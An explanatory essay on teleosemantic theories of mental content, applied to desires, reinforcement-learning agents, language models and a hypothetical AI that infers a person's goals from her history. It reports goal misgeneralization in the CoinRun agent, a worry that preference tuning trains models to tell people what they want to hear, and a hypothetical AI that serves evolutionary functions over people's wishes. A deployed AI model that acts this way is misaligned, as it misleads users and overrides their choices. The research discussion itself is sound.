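The desire to die is difficult for another reason. Someone can act on it, but doing so can't have rewarded anyone and would rarely have helped their genes to spread. Recombination plausibly explains its content, since people learn what dying is from thoughts about other people and animals and can then think about their own death. But on Kingsbury's account of Millikan, a product inherits *all* the further functions of the mechanism that made it. The mechanisms that form desires presumably have the further function of helping us survive and reproduce, so a desire to die would have that function as well as that of bringing about death. Similarly, the couple's intention to avoid pregnancy would have the function of helping them reproduce.

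This isn't a contradiction, since one item can have functions that conflict. Millikan can say that only one of them fixes the content, because the systems that plan actions use the desire as a plan for dying, not for surviving. But her account then depends mainly on the rule for combining concepts and on how the planning systems use the result. Papineau also has to limit his claim that a desire's content is the effect that selection favoured it for producing, so that it covers only basic desires such as thirst. The content of other desires depends on concepts that basic desires and beliefs have helped to fix. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy comments that he would have to work out this solution in detail for it to be fully convincing.

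### Quarks, faces and democracy

Recombination also needs concepts to combine, and some of ours have little to do with food or mates. Christopher Peacocke and others have argued that teleological theories can't explain thoughts about things that had no suitable effect on fitness. Some of those things lie in the future or don't exist. Others, such as quarks, affect everything and are present everywhere, so our ancestors couldn't have done better by responding to them where they were present.

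The natural reply is that learning and culture can also confer functions. Papineau thinks a concept such as "toothpick" may have gained its function through learning, if a child kept using it because it helped her deal with toothpicks. He adds that parents pass on some ways of thinking other than through their genes, and that people who inherit a useful way of thinking may leave more descendants, who inherit it in turn.

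Millikan gives a more detailed account of how general mechanisms can produce specific concepts. Natural selection may have favoured a mechanism for recognising individual people by their faces. When Joan meets a new colleague, this mechanism acquires the more specific purpose of recognising *him*, although he played no part in human evolution. Other mechanisms might do the same for animal species. A concept of this kind refers to whatever the mechanism has acquired the purpose of recognising, so Joan can be wrong about nearly everything else to do with her colleague and still be thinking about him.

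This works well for people and species, which we can meet again and again, but less well for democracy. Democracies have no common appearance that a mechanism could detect, and people who know all the facts about a country can disagree about whether it is one. Most of us learn the concept from what others say, so one could turn to the history of the word. People have used it for more than two thousand years, presumably because it helped them coordinate. But it has helped them in many ways, from organising votes to praising their own side, and it isn't clear which of these uses should determine its meaning. Joan's own learning might also support a different meaning from the one supported by the word's history. If she learned "democracy" only from examples of countries with elections, her concept could be about elections while the public word was about something more.

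No other naturalistic theory has made this clear either, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says, but the problem affects many of the desires that people care about most. To say what would satisfy Joan's desire to live in a democracy, a teleosemanticist first has to explain what Joan means by "democracy", and the existing accounts of learned and inherited functions don't explain that.

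## A game-playing network and a language model: training as selection

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that determines how strongly one unit affects the other. If training gives a network's internal states functions, then teleosemantics applies to them. Engineers can record everything that shaped the network, whereas nobody recorded which foods rewarded Joan as a child or kept her ancestors alive.

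### How training changes a network

The usual method of training is gradient descent. As *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) explains, the weights start as small random numbers and then change step by step to reduce the network's error. The program measures how far the output is from the desired one, which gives a cost *C*. For each weight *w*, it calculates the slope d*C*/d*w*, meaning how fast the cost would rise if that weight went up. It then moves the weight a little in the opposite direction:

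new *w* = old *w* − *η* × d*C*/d*w*

Here *η* is a small number that sets the step size. If a weight is 0.50, the slope is 2, and *η* is 0.01, the new weight is 0.48. Training repeats this update many times for all the weights.

Training a network resembles natural selection in one important respect. The behavior of earlier versions explains why the present version is as it is, much as the pumping of earlier hearts explains why there are hearts now. But organisms vary, compete and leave offspring, whereas gradient descent adjusts a single network. No rival versions are produced, because the program calculates which small change would lower the training loss and makes it.

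Something can have a function without having offspring, as Garson argued in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (2016), but the version of the theory in Garson's *Functions and Populations* (2024) still requires a population whose members affect one another. One could try applying this to circuits, which are groups of connections inside a network. Circuits affect one another because an error that one circuit has removed no longer causes the others to change. But gradient descent mostly reshapes circuits instead of keeping some and dropping others, and it is unclear whether something that changes at every step has been *retained* in Garson's sense. Engineers select more literally when they train several networks and keep the best, though a few rounds of this would explain little about what is inside the network they keep.

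Millikan's derived functions offer another way to give a network's states functions. Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* discusses Garson's complaint that Millikan's theory can't cover behaviour an animal has learned through reward. A defender can answer that such behaviour inherits functions from the animal's learning mechanism. Similarly, engineers keep using gradient descent because it produces networks with low loss, so the states it forms could have the derived function of keeping loss low. The drawback is that these functions would come partly from what engineers want, like the purposes of Dennett's hibernation robot.

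Several philosophers who write about AI follow Shea instead. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) lists three processes that can determine what counts as success on Shea's theory: natural selection, contributing to a single organism's persistence, and learning from feedback. The last seems to describe training well. An outcome counts as a success if it produced the feedback that made a network behave as it now does, whether or not anything competed.

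### A coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to play a video game called CoinRun. A figure starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The network receives the screen image and chooses the figure's moves. Touching the coin ended the level and earned a reward of 10, the only reward available. Training made the network more likely to choose moves that led to reward. It ran for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall.

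The team then put the coin in random places. The trained network, or agent, still got past enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. It sometimes touched the coin by accident, so its score has to be compared with a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (*CoinRun*, 2023) trained an agent the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the levels, compared with 55.50% for a simple program that only ran or jumped to the right. The researchers think the agent may have done better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in plain view behind it.

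Langosco and colleagues tested whether the agent was heading for the end wall by letting the figure pass through it. The agent reached the wall 114 times and carried on through it every time, so "move right" describes its behaviour better than "go to the wall".

The network also has a second part, called the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses these estimates to adjust the part that chooses moves. The team compared the critic's estimates for 950 images, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. When the wall was permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the figure reached the wall, yet the figure kept going. So the same rewards had shaped two parts of one network towards different outcomes.

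Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, looked for signs of the coin in the agent's internal activity. They trained a second program to decide when the agent should hand over to an expert player. One version, which was given the screen image, handed over 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when there was none. Another version, which was given only the agent's internal activity, handed over less often when there was a coin (6.1% of the time) than when there wasn't (13.4%), and did so mostly near ledges. The researchers suggest that the agent doesn't represent the coin at all. The evidence is indirect, because the second program could have failed to use information that was there, but it fits the agent's behavior.

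### One record, two contents

Millikan and Neander developed their theories for animals, so applying them to this agent takes some extrapolation. Suppose the network has an internal state, G, that makes the figure move right.

On a theory like Millikan's, we ask what past successes depended on. Training strengthened the connection between G and moving right because moving right earned reward, and it earned reward because the coin was there. If the designers had removed only the coin, moving right would have earned nothing, whereas removing only the wall would not have changed the reward. So G means that the coin is to the right, and it directs the figure to the coin.

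On a theory like Neander's, what G means depends on what the network was sensitive to. Training can only strengthen responses that a network actually makes, so if the coin never affected the network's activity, training can't have favoured the network for responding to coins. The network did respond to things like ledges and monsters, so on this theory G means something like "the way ahead is to the right".

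Suppose the figure has just jumped over a coin and is still running right. According to the first theory, G is false and the agent is failing to do what G is for. According to the second, G may be accurate. This is the same dispute as the one about the frog. Anyone with the original code could replay the agent's training, but that wouldn't settle the dispute, whereas with frogs one could hope that better evidence about their ancestors would help.

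The two theories also disagree about whether the agent has the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralization" for cases in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the intended one. On the success-based theory, this agent's goal is still the coin, and it fails because conditions are no longer Normal. But the researchers define goals by behaviour. They ask whether the agent's path is more probable if it is pursuing some goal or if it is a "device" that follows a fixed rule from what it observes to what it does. An agent misgeneralizes if its reward is low and, on average,

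*p*(path | agent) > *p*(path | device).

In a test of the definition on a small grid, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path was goal-directed when it led to the goal's former location, and 0.0674 when it wandered at random after the starting point had changed. The method is close to Dennett's test because it chooses the description that better predicts the behaviour. By that standard, the CoinRun agent's goal is to move right.

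One could also doubt that G represents anything. A network that has only learned a strong tendency to press "right" might have the function of reaching coins without representing coins, walls or directions, just as the blink reflex protects the eye without representing sand. Langosco and colleagues don't claim that their agents plan, and they say goal misgeneralization can occur in a network that hasn't learned to search for the best action.

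Another of their experiments is harder for the success-based theory. They rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, and then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. During training, the rewarded object was always both yellow and a line, and unlike with the coin and the wall, success didn't depend on one feature more than the other. The theory therefore seems to leave the content as undecided as that of Dennett's "glug". Under a theory based on sensitivity, we can say that the agent mostly represented something yellow.

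Small changes to the training history can make such disputes less pressing. In the experiments by Langosco and colleagues, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level went for the coin wherever it was. Under both theories, an agent can count as representing the coin once it responds to the coin and gets rewards by reaching it.

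*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why ordinary training can miss the intended goal. If the intended goal and a substitute call for different behaviour only in rare situations, an agent that pursues the substitute loses almost no reward on average. The paper proposes training the agent to minimise its greatest *regret*, the gap between the reward it received in a situation and the most it could have received there. An idealised version of this method is guaranteed to avoid the problem, but existing versions still fail sometimes, though less often than ordinary training.

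Armstrong and colleagues tried a different method, an algorithm called ACE. It used the rewards from ordinary training levels and unrewarded images from the new ones to form two hypotheses about what the reward was for, reaching the coin or reaching the right-hand end. A person could then choose between them by looking at one image for each. After further training on the chosen hypothesis, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. Without the human choice, an agent that pursued both goals got it in 65.42%. The original rewards fitted both hypotheses equally well, so ACE couldn't have used them to identify the one its designers meant.

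### Learning from human judgements

In CoinRun, the reward came from the game itself. Many other systems learn from what people say, which adds a step between the network and the world. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a network called SmartCredit that gives a mortgage applicant, Lucie, a credit score of 550. She asks what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank can show her the network's 150,000 connections and their weights, but that wouldn't answer her question. It can also tell her that the designers trained SmartCredit on millions of old cases, adjusting it until its scores came close to those human assessors had given. With different examples, the same program might have learned to identify people's political affiliations.

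Cappelen and Dever think the meaning of such a system's outputs depends on facts outside the system, including its history. To explain why SmartCredit's output is about high risk, they adapt Kripke's idea that a word's reference depends on the chain of uses that led to the present one. They use teleosemantics to explain *predication*, which is what makes the system apply a property to Lucie instead of just producing her name and a term for the property side by side.

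If we also used teleosemantics to decide what the score means, the CoinRun problem would return. SmartCredit succeeded in training whenever its score matched the assessors', so 550 could mean either that Lucie is a poor risk or that an assessor would have given her 550. If the assessors were unfair to people from her neighbourhood and SmartCredit copied them, its score would be mistaken on the first reading and correct on the second.

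The same question arises for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In pre-training, a model first learns to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. Later training makes it more useful, often by preference tuning, in which people compare pairs of answers and the model becomes more likely to give the kind they prefer.

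In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the states inside a language model can be about the world without anyone interpreting them. They think the causal requirement is easy to meet, because the people who wrote its training text dealt with the world. Similarly, most of us can think about enriched uranium without ever having been near it. The model also needs a function that involves the world. They accept that its immediate function is to predict tokens, but argue that it can have further functions that it performs *by* predicting tokens.

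Their main argument concerns preference tuning. If judges rank pairs of answers only by accuracy, and training makes the more accurate kind more probable, then training favours internal states that help the model give true answers. Those states acquire the function of tracking the relevant facts, and they misrepresent when they fail to track them. The model needn't be especially accurate for its states to have this function, just as the eyeblink reflex needn't be useful every time to have a function.

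But the judges may be wrong. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, mention the worry that this stage teaches models to tell people what they want to hear. If every judge believes a popular myth, training rewards the answer that repeats it. Strictly, the judges' approval earned the reward, and truth helped only as far as the judges could recognise it. A defender could reply that truth explains most of the approval. That is plausible for questions the judges can check, but for the rest, a state might have the function of tracking what people find convincing.

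### Does predicting text involve the world?

Coelho Mollo and Millière also give a more tentative argument about pre-training. There are many more possible descriptions than situations, so memorising descriptions would be much less efficient than tracking the situation and predicting the words from that. Even training that rewards only prediction may therefore favour states that track what the text is about.

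Their clearest example is Othello-GPT, a small language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It never received the rules or an image of the board, yet it usually predicted legal moves. The researchers then trained *probes*, separate programs that try to read some fact from a model's internal activity. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the probes identified whether each square was black, white or empty with an error rate of only 1.7%.

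A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use what the probe finds. The activity might just contain a record of the moves, from which the probe has learned to compute the position. Baker and colleagues distinguish states that carry useful information in a usable form from states that a system uses. Nanda and colleagues tested for use by changing the activity directly. When they flipped a square from "yours" to "mine", the model's predictions changed in ways that fitted the altered board. So the state helps to produce the predictions, and it presumably developed because it made them more accurate.

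This is good evidence that training produced a state for keeping track of *something*, but it is less clear that the state tracks a board. The moves completely determine the position, so the state could instead be a summary of the moves. Flipping a square doesn't help to decide, because it makes the state wrong about both the board and the moves. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge a different limitation, that Othello has fixed rules and ordinary text does not. They expect pre-training to produce states about the world only in limited areas.

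They also suggest that a model can use examples in a prompt to take on a new task, such as matching colour words to the numbers computers use for colours. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the resulting states have no training history of their own. A teleosemanticist would probably have to attribute derived functions to them.

Adding pictures doesn't solve the problem on its own. The system CLIP learned to match images with captions. It receives images of real things, but its training rewarded only correct matching, so Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that its states have functions involving the world. They conclude that neither cameras nor a body is necessary or sufficient for this kind of meaning.

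Goldstein and Levinstein are more confident about language models. They consider five conditions from theories of representation. One is that a representation must have come from a process of selection, and they argue that training satisfies it. They are less sure that these models have beliefs and desires, because those also require stable dispositions to act. They think the way models play games suggests such dispositions but doesn't settle the question.

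In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) thinks that pre-training selects only for predicting text. A model trained on a sophisticated artificial language whose words refer to nothing would presumably learn to predict that language well too, so good prediction doesn't show that a model has states about the world. This seems right, but on a historical theory two equally successful models can differ in what their states are about. If tracking the board explains why Othello-GPT improved, its states may be about the board, even though another model could predict meaningless strings just as well.

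Grindrod also finds it odd that a minor stage like preference tuning could determine whether a language model's states have content, when pre-training is mainly responsible for what the model can do. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether a system has content is a separate question from how capable it is, since simple organisms can have states with content and an impressive system might have none. Their reply is convincing on this point, but it would still be surprising if a short final stage gave content to states that had worked in much the same way before it.

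### Meaningful words without meaningful states

Grindrod thinks a model's *words* can be meaningful even if its internal states are not. Millikan treats words and grammatical forms as conventions with their own histories. People keep using a form because it does something that benefits both speakers and hearers, which she calls its *stabilizing function*. For example, the function of the statement form is to produce true beliefs in hearers. A particular statement has this function even if nobody believes it or no thought lies behind it.

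A sentence belongs to such a history only if the words' past usefulness helps explain why they appear again. If an ant happens to trace "Nero played while Rome burned" in the sand, the past usefulness of those words doesn't explain why they appear there. Grindrod argues that it does help explain a language model's words, because the model trained on a record of people using words for various purposes and became sensitive to what led them to choose each word. So when the model writes "Birmingham", the word belongs to the same history as when a person writes it.

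This account helps explain how a chatbot's answer could be false. "The kettle is on" has a truth condition because of what people have done with such sentences, whatever the model's internal states are about. But it is hard to say which programs the account covers. Grindrod excludes a program that picks each word using only the word before it, because such a shallow analysis is unlikely to capture why people use the words. Yet that program also repeats words that people kept using because they were useful. Grindrod accepts that stabilizing functions play a rather different role in explaining what models write than in explaining what human speakers say.

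### Correlation, use and beginnings

More recent work focuses on what would show that a model represents the world. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) discuss the finding that larger models increasingly treat the same inputs as similar, even when their designs or kinds of training data differ. Some researchers conclude that the models are converging on the structure of reality. Landau and Keren object that this evidence is correlational and can't establish what a state is about or when it is wrong. They also describe a 2026 mathematical result by Gröger and colleagues that chance correlations increase with model size. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, much of the apparent convergence disappeared.

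Landau and Keren see teleosemantics as a promising approach, especially Shea's version, in which functions can come from learning. They recommend finding out which parts of a model use a given state and what that state contributes to a particular task. This would avoid some mistakes about what models represent, but judging by the CoinRun agent, it might not be enough. Someone could know exactly how each part of that network works and what every reward was for, and still have to choose between the content Millikan's theory assigns and the content Neander's assigns.

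Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, raises a more basic doubt. Teleosemantics explains why a representation has one content and not another, but not how representations first arose. According to Wu, the theory applies only to a state that the rest of the system already uses to guide behaviour, so it leaves unexplained how the system came to use its states in that organised way. Wu agrees that natural selection itself doesn't presuppose representation, and doesn't think teleosemantics is wrong about content.

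Networks may give a teleosemanticist a partial answer. Before training, a network's later layers already respond to the earlier ones, but the weights are random and no state has any function. Training changes how the layers affect one another, and after enough of it some states affect behaviour as they do *because* of what they corresponded to in the past. The network didn't need to have a representation already in order to acquire one. Wu could reply that the later layers still respond only to numbers, which isn't the same as responding to what the numbers are about. The teleosemanticist would say that responding to numbers with the right history is all there is to responding to what they are about.

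## An AI that infers human goals from history

If history fixes what people want, someone who knew enough about Joan's past could work out her desires without asking her. Suppose a company has an AI study human evolution, Joan's culture and her life so far, and then list what she wants. Nobody seems to have built such a system or proposed the whole procedure, so this is a thought experiment.

The AI would have to decide which selection process counts and find out what success in that process depended on. It would then have to find out what reinforced Joan's own behaviour, derive the contents of her desires, and check the results against what she does and says. Researchers have built systems that do parts of this job, mostly in inverse reinforcement learning. Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, which uses a reward to produce behaviour, as in CoinRun, this method starts with behaviour and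 looks for a reward that would explain it.

### Which process, and what did success depend on?

Joan's genes, habits and customs each have their own history, and together they can give one action several functions. The AI can't learn from any record which of these histories determines what she wants, because that depends on what wanting is. Papineau would have the AI look to natural selection for basic desires such as thirst and to learning for many others, while Dretske would have it look at what reinforces Joan's behaviour now. The AI's designers would have to settle this dispute before it could start inferring her goals.

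The choice matters because a process can select for one thing by producing creatures that want another. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) demonstrate this in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* using a simulated creature. It lives on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness goes up by one for every time step it isn't hungry, and a meal keeps hunger away for only one step. Drinking adds nothing to its fitness, but the creature can't eat while thirsty.

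The creature learned from a reward function that the researchers gave it, not directly from its fitness. The function assigned a number to each combination of hunger and thirst, and the creature learned to get as much reward as it could over a lifetime of 75,000 steps. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions and compared the fitness each led to. The table shows the best.

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
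|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The creature was hungry most of the time, so the top row mattered most, and there it loses an extra 0.04 for being thirsty. Some reward functions depended only on hunger, as fitness does, and every function that outperformed the best of them penalised thirst. The penalty had to be about the right size, because creatures that were rewarded too much for not being thirsty neglected their food.

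An AI that knew only how fitness worked might conclude that this creature wants food and doesn't care about water. To do better, it would have to work out how each kind of behaviour helped, including that drinking helped because thirst prevents eating. Singh and colleagues found the best reward by trying every candidate rather than letting rewards evolve. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) describes a more lifelike simulation in which agents inherit a reward function from a parent, learn from it, and are born and die at rates that depend on age and energy.

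For real people, the AI could compare humans with other apes, study the genes behind taste and appetite, and look at how people live where they still hunt and gather. But desires don't fossilise, and nobody knows how often a particular ancestor's craving led to a meal. Part of the problem is lost evidence, which also makes it hard to tell what the stegosaurus's fins were for. Even with a perfect record, the AI would still need Papineau's rule about specific functions, or some alternative, to decide whether the desire is for a sweet taste, for having children, or for something in between.

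### Watching someone learn

Joan's lifetime should be easier to study than her ancestors'. In principle, someone could have recorded every sweet she ate as a child and what she did next. Most of that record doesn't exist, but suppose the AI had it.

In *Learning from a Learner*, Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) studied what an observer can infer about a learner's goals by watching the learner improve. In their example, Alice learns a board game by playing against her grandfather while her friend Bob, who doesn't know the game or speak their language, watches. They ask whether Bob could work out the aim of the game from the way Alice improves, and end up playing better than she does. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the player is already an expert, but they assume that she is still improving, which makes her mistakes and corrections informative too.

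A learner's *policy*, *π*, gives the probability that it will take each action in each situation. Jacq and colleagues assume that when the learner replaces an old policy with a new one, the probability of taking action *a* in situation *s* becomes

*π*<sub>new</sub>(*a* | *s*) ∝ exp(*Q*<sub>old</sub>(*s*, *a*) / *α*)

Here *Q*<sub>old</sub> is roughly the total future reward the learner can expect if it takes the action and then carries on as before, and *α* sets how much it experiments. The observer can use the logarithm of the new probability to recover *Q*<sub>old</sub>, apart from an unknown amount that is the same for every action in that situation. Subtracting what the learner could expect after the action leaves the reward for the action itself. The inferred reward may still differ from the true reward, but only in ways that don't change which policy is best.

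In a small grid world, the learner moved at random and then improved its policy once, which gave it a score of 0.72. An observer that knew both policies exactly inferred a reward from them, trained on it, and scored 5.68, the highest possible. In a harder test, the observer saw only 1,000 of the learner's moves after each update. It still outscored learners that used three of four learning methods, and on average it scored slightly below learners that used the fourth.

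The team also tested simulated robots, on a scale where 0 is the learner's score when the observer began watching and 1 is its score when the observer stopped. Observers scored 1.54, 1.40 and 1.53 with three of the robots, but −0.99 with the fourth, a hopper, far below the learner's starting score. The researchers suggest that because the hopper often fell over early in training and stayed down, the observer took lying on the ground to be rewarding.

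An AI that studied Joan could make the same mistake. If she spent years trying to learn the violin and mostly produced screeches, a careless AI might conclude that she wanted to screech. Millikan's theory avoids this error because only the successes count. But to use the theory, the AI must already know which outcomes were successes, which is part of what it is trying to find out.

Later methods relax some of Jacq and colleagues' assumptions and add others. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020), the observer sees the learner's behaviour and the settings that define each of its policies. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) doesn't require the settings, but it assumes that the observer knows the learner's update rule and step size, which nobody knows in Joan's case.

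Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, prove that some of these limits apply whatever method is used. They first consider a learner whose average shortfall from the best possible reward shrinks towards zero. If it takes the same action every time, its behaviour is perfect whether only that action brings a reward or all actions are equally rewarding. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the learner could keep acting this way in either case. An observer of such a learner can find out which action is best but, in general, nothing about how the others compare.

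An observer can learn more from someone who makes mistakes in a regular way. Suppose Joan is more likely to choose a snack the more she expects to enjoy it, and that she takes chocolate 80% of the time and fruit 20%. On the model that Abdel Sadek and colleagues use, chocolate is then more rewarding to her than fruit by

ln(0.8 / 0.2) / *β* ≈ 1.39 / *β*

where *β* measures how consistently she picks what she expects to like better. If *β* is 1, the difference is 1.39, and if *β* is 2, it is only 0.69. So the AI can't tell from her choices alone how much she prefers chocolate. It has to assume something about how reliably she acts on her preferences, and the researchers acknowledge that their model doesn't capture the limits of human rationality.

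### Sweets or company?

Joan's visits to the sweet jar at reception show which parts of a record are useful. She might go for the sweets or for a chat with the receptionist. Suppose the AI considers only these two goals and starts by thinking them equally likely. Bayes' rule tells it to multiply the odds by a ratio after each day:

new odds = old odds × P(what Joan did | company) / P(what Joan did | sweets)

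On most days, the jar is full and the receptionist is at the desk. Suppose that on such days Joan has a 90% chance of going, whichever goal she has. Each visit then multiplies the AI's odds between the goals by 0.9/0.9, which is 1, so even a thousand such visits would leave the odds unchanged.

Then the receptionist takes three days off. Joan knows this, and the jar is still full. If she wants sweets, there is still a 90% chance that she goes, and so a 10% chance that she stays away. If she wants company, suppose there is a 90% chance that she stays away. She stays away on all three days.

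| What the AI observes | Odds multiplied by | Odds of company to sweets |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 1 to 1 |
| 1,000 visits with sweets and receptionist | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| First day without the receptionist | 9 | 9 to 1 |
| Second day | 9 | 81 to 1 |
| Third day | 9 | 729 to 1 |

The AI is now more than 99% confident that Joan goes for the company. Even if it had started out thinking sweets were ten times as likely as company, it would now favour company by about 73 to 1.

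These numbers overstate the evidence because they are calculated as if the three days were independent. If Joan had a cold that week, one cause would explain all three absences. The calculation also leaves out other explanations. Joan may want the sweets but feel awkward taking them from an empty desk, in which case an AI that didn't consider this possibility would be very confident in the wrong conclusion.

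History helps here by supplying occasions when only one of the two goals was met. If the receptionist now never misses a day and the jar is never empty, Joan's current visits don't show which goal she is pursuing. But if the jar was often empty in her first month at the company, and she kept coming back after a good chat, those few weeks could give the AI more evidence than all the years since.

Someone could also find out what Joan wants by emptying the jar tomorrow. That would be quicker than reconstructing her first month, and it would test what she wants now, which may have changed. So the case for using history is strongest when an experiment would be impossible or cruel, as with the desire for a child. It is also strong when behaviour has become a habit that no longer responds to its results.

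Dennett could accept this calculation, since it compares two interpretations by how well they predict Joan's behaviour. A teleosemanticist would add that if conversation reinforced her visits in that first month, that reinforcement also makes company the purpose of the visits.

But Bayes' rule can't settle disputes between theories of content. Millikan's theory and Neander's agree about everything the CoinRun agent has done and will do, so no observation changes the odds between them. Somebody would have to choose a theory for the AI before it could turn a record of what reinforced Joan into a list of what she wants.

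### Goals that change

Joan's goals change during the day. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, points out that the rewards behind behaviour are hard to identify partly because goals change with circumstances. Even when the reward is fixed, many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that if the reward can change, this ambiguity can arise again at every step. Researchers therefore have to limit the possibilities, for example by assuming that goals switch rarely or shift gradually.

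Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, made the second assumption about mice in a labyrinth. In an earlier experiment, mice had wandered freely in the dark for seven hours through a maze with 127 junctions and end points. Ten of them were short of water and could drink at one end point. Another ten had not gone short and had no water in the maze. The researchers supposed that a mouse's reward for being at place *s* at time *t* is a mixture of a few "goal maps":

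*r*<sub>*t*</sub>(*s*) = *α*<sub>1,*t*</sub> *u*<sub>1</sub>(*s*) + *α*<sub>2,*t*</sub> *u*<sub>2</sub>(*s*) + …

Each map *u* shows how rewarding every place is for one goal, and its weight *α* is how much that goal matters at the moment. The program worked out the maps and the weights from the routes alone. For the thirsty mice, it found one map with a high reward at the water and another with a high reward at home. Water mattered more at the start of a trip, and home mattered more after about six seconds. For the other mice, it found a home map and an "explore" map that rewarded leaving home and going into the maze. The model predicted new routes much better than models with a single fixed reward did.

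The method needs over a hundred trips, and the researchers admit that a single decision may give no information about which goal is active. They also grouped similar trips together before the analysis, which removed roughly the first 25 for each mouse. They welcomed this because they weren't studying learning. Dretske would have wanted those trips most of all, because that was when the mice learned which turns led to water.

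Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, let the reward depend on where the mouse has just been. Using longer stretches of the same experiment, they found three modes, which they call water, home and explore. In the explore mode, the inferred reward for a mouse already at the water was higher for leaving (1.0) than for staying (0.4), which makes sense because the port gave water at most once every 90 seconds. But the "history" in their model is only the last place or two, and they assume the mice were already acting optimally for whatever internal reward they had.

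Ke and colleagues also compared their inferred rewards with dopamine levels, using another dataset recorded from the brains of mice wandering around an empty arena. The correlation was 0.40 and 0.48 in two of the five modes, and between 0.04 and 0.27 in the others. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which used the same arena data, reports a correlation of around 0.3. The match isn't close, but it is some evidence that the methods detect something real in the animal. As with the mice that couldn't taste sweetness, even a perfect match with a reward signal wouldn't show what a mouse wants.

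### What people say they want

Unlike a mouse, Joan can tell the AI what she wants, but she may be wrong, as she was about her visits to the café. People also state their goals with ordinary circumstances in mind and don't consider unusual ones.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat the reward its designer wrote down as evidence about what the designer wants, not as the goal itself, and should interpret that evidence in light of the situations the designer had in mind. This assumes, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains, that a designer is likely to choose a reward if it leads to behaviour they really want *in the training environment*.

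Suppose a designer tests a delivery robot on grass and paths, and rewards it for taking short routes. The reward would have worked equally well in those tests whether the designer liked the robot crossing ice, disliked it or didn't care, so it is no evidence about ice. A robot that reasons this way will go around a frozen pond until it knows more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that this approach can reduce the harmful side effects of badly specified rewards. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the approach to several environments. Designers write a separate reward for each one, and the robot treats all the rewards as evidence of one underlying goal. This made the designers' job easier and improved the robots' performance.

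An AI could treat Joan's statements similarly. When she told her dentist that she would give up sugar, she was probably thinking of office cakes, not the glucose someone might give her if she fainted. The AI therefore needs a history of the statement as well as of the desire. It has to know what Joan had encountered when she said it and which alternatives she had considered. It can learn much of this because it happened recently and Joan can answer questions about it.

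The same mathematics could badly mislead the AI if it assumed the wrong designer. Inverse reward design assumes that the designer has roughly solved the problem Singh and colleagues posed, of finding a reward that makes an agent do what the designer wants. Suppose the AI treated natural selection as the designer and Joan's appetites as the reward. It would take her liking for sweet things as evidence of an underlying goal of reproducing. It might then regard a couple's contraceptives as an obstacle to what they really want. The inference would be valid, but the AI isn't supposed to serve natural selection.

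### Is a function worth serving?

Suppose the AI avoids that mistake and correctly identifies what each of Joan's appetites was selected for, what reinforced her habits, and what she wants. These facts alone don't imply that anyone should help her get what she wants. Functions are facts about the past, and people often reject what they were selected or trained to do. Joan can accept the AI's explanation of her sweet tooth and still want help resisting sweets.

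*Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) distinguishes several things that designers could try to make a powerful AI serve. One is what people prefer, or would prefer if they were better informed. Another is whatever a fair procedure, such as a referendum, selects. A third is a moral goal, either named directly ("benefit all sentient beings") or described indirectly ("whatever the true moral theory endorses"). Joan's desires, once the AI has found them, would count as preferences, but the evolutionary functions of her appetites don't fit any of these categories.

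Dale and Saad doubt that an AI should always serve people's preferences, since some people are sadists. They suggest that doing so may be fine for a personal assistant that can affect only its user, but not for a system that could shape humanity's whole future.

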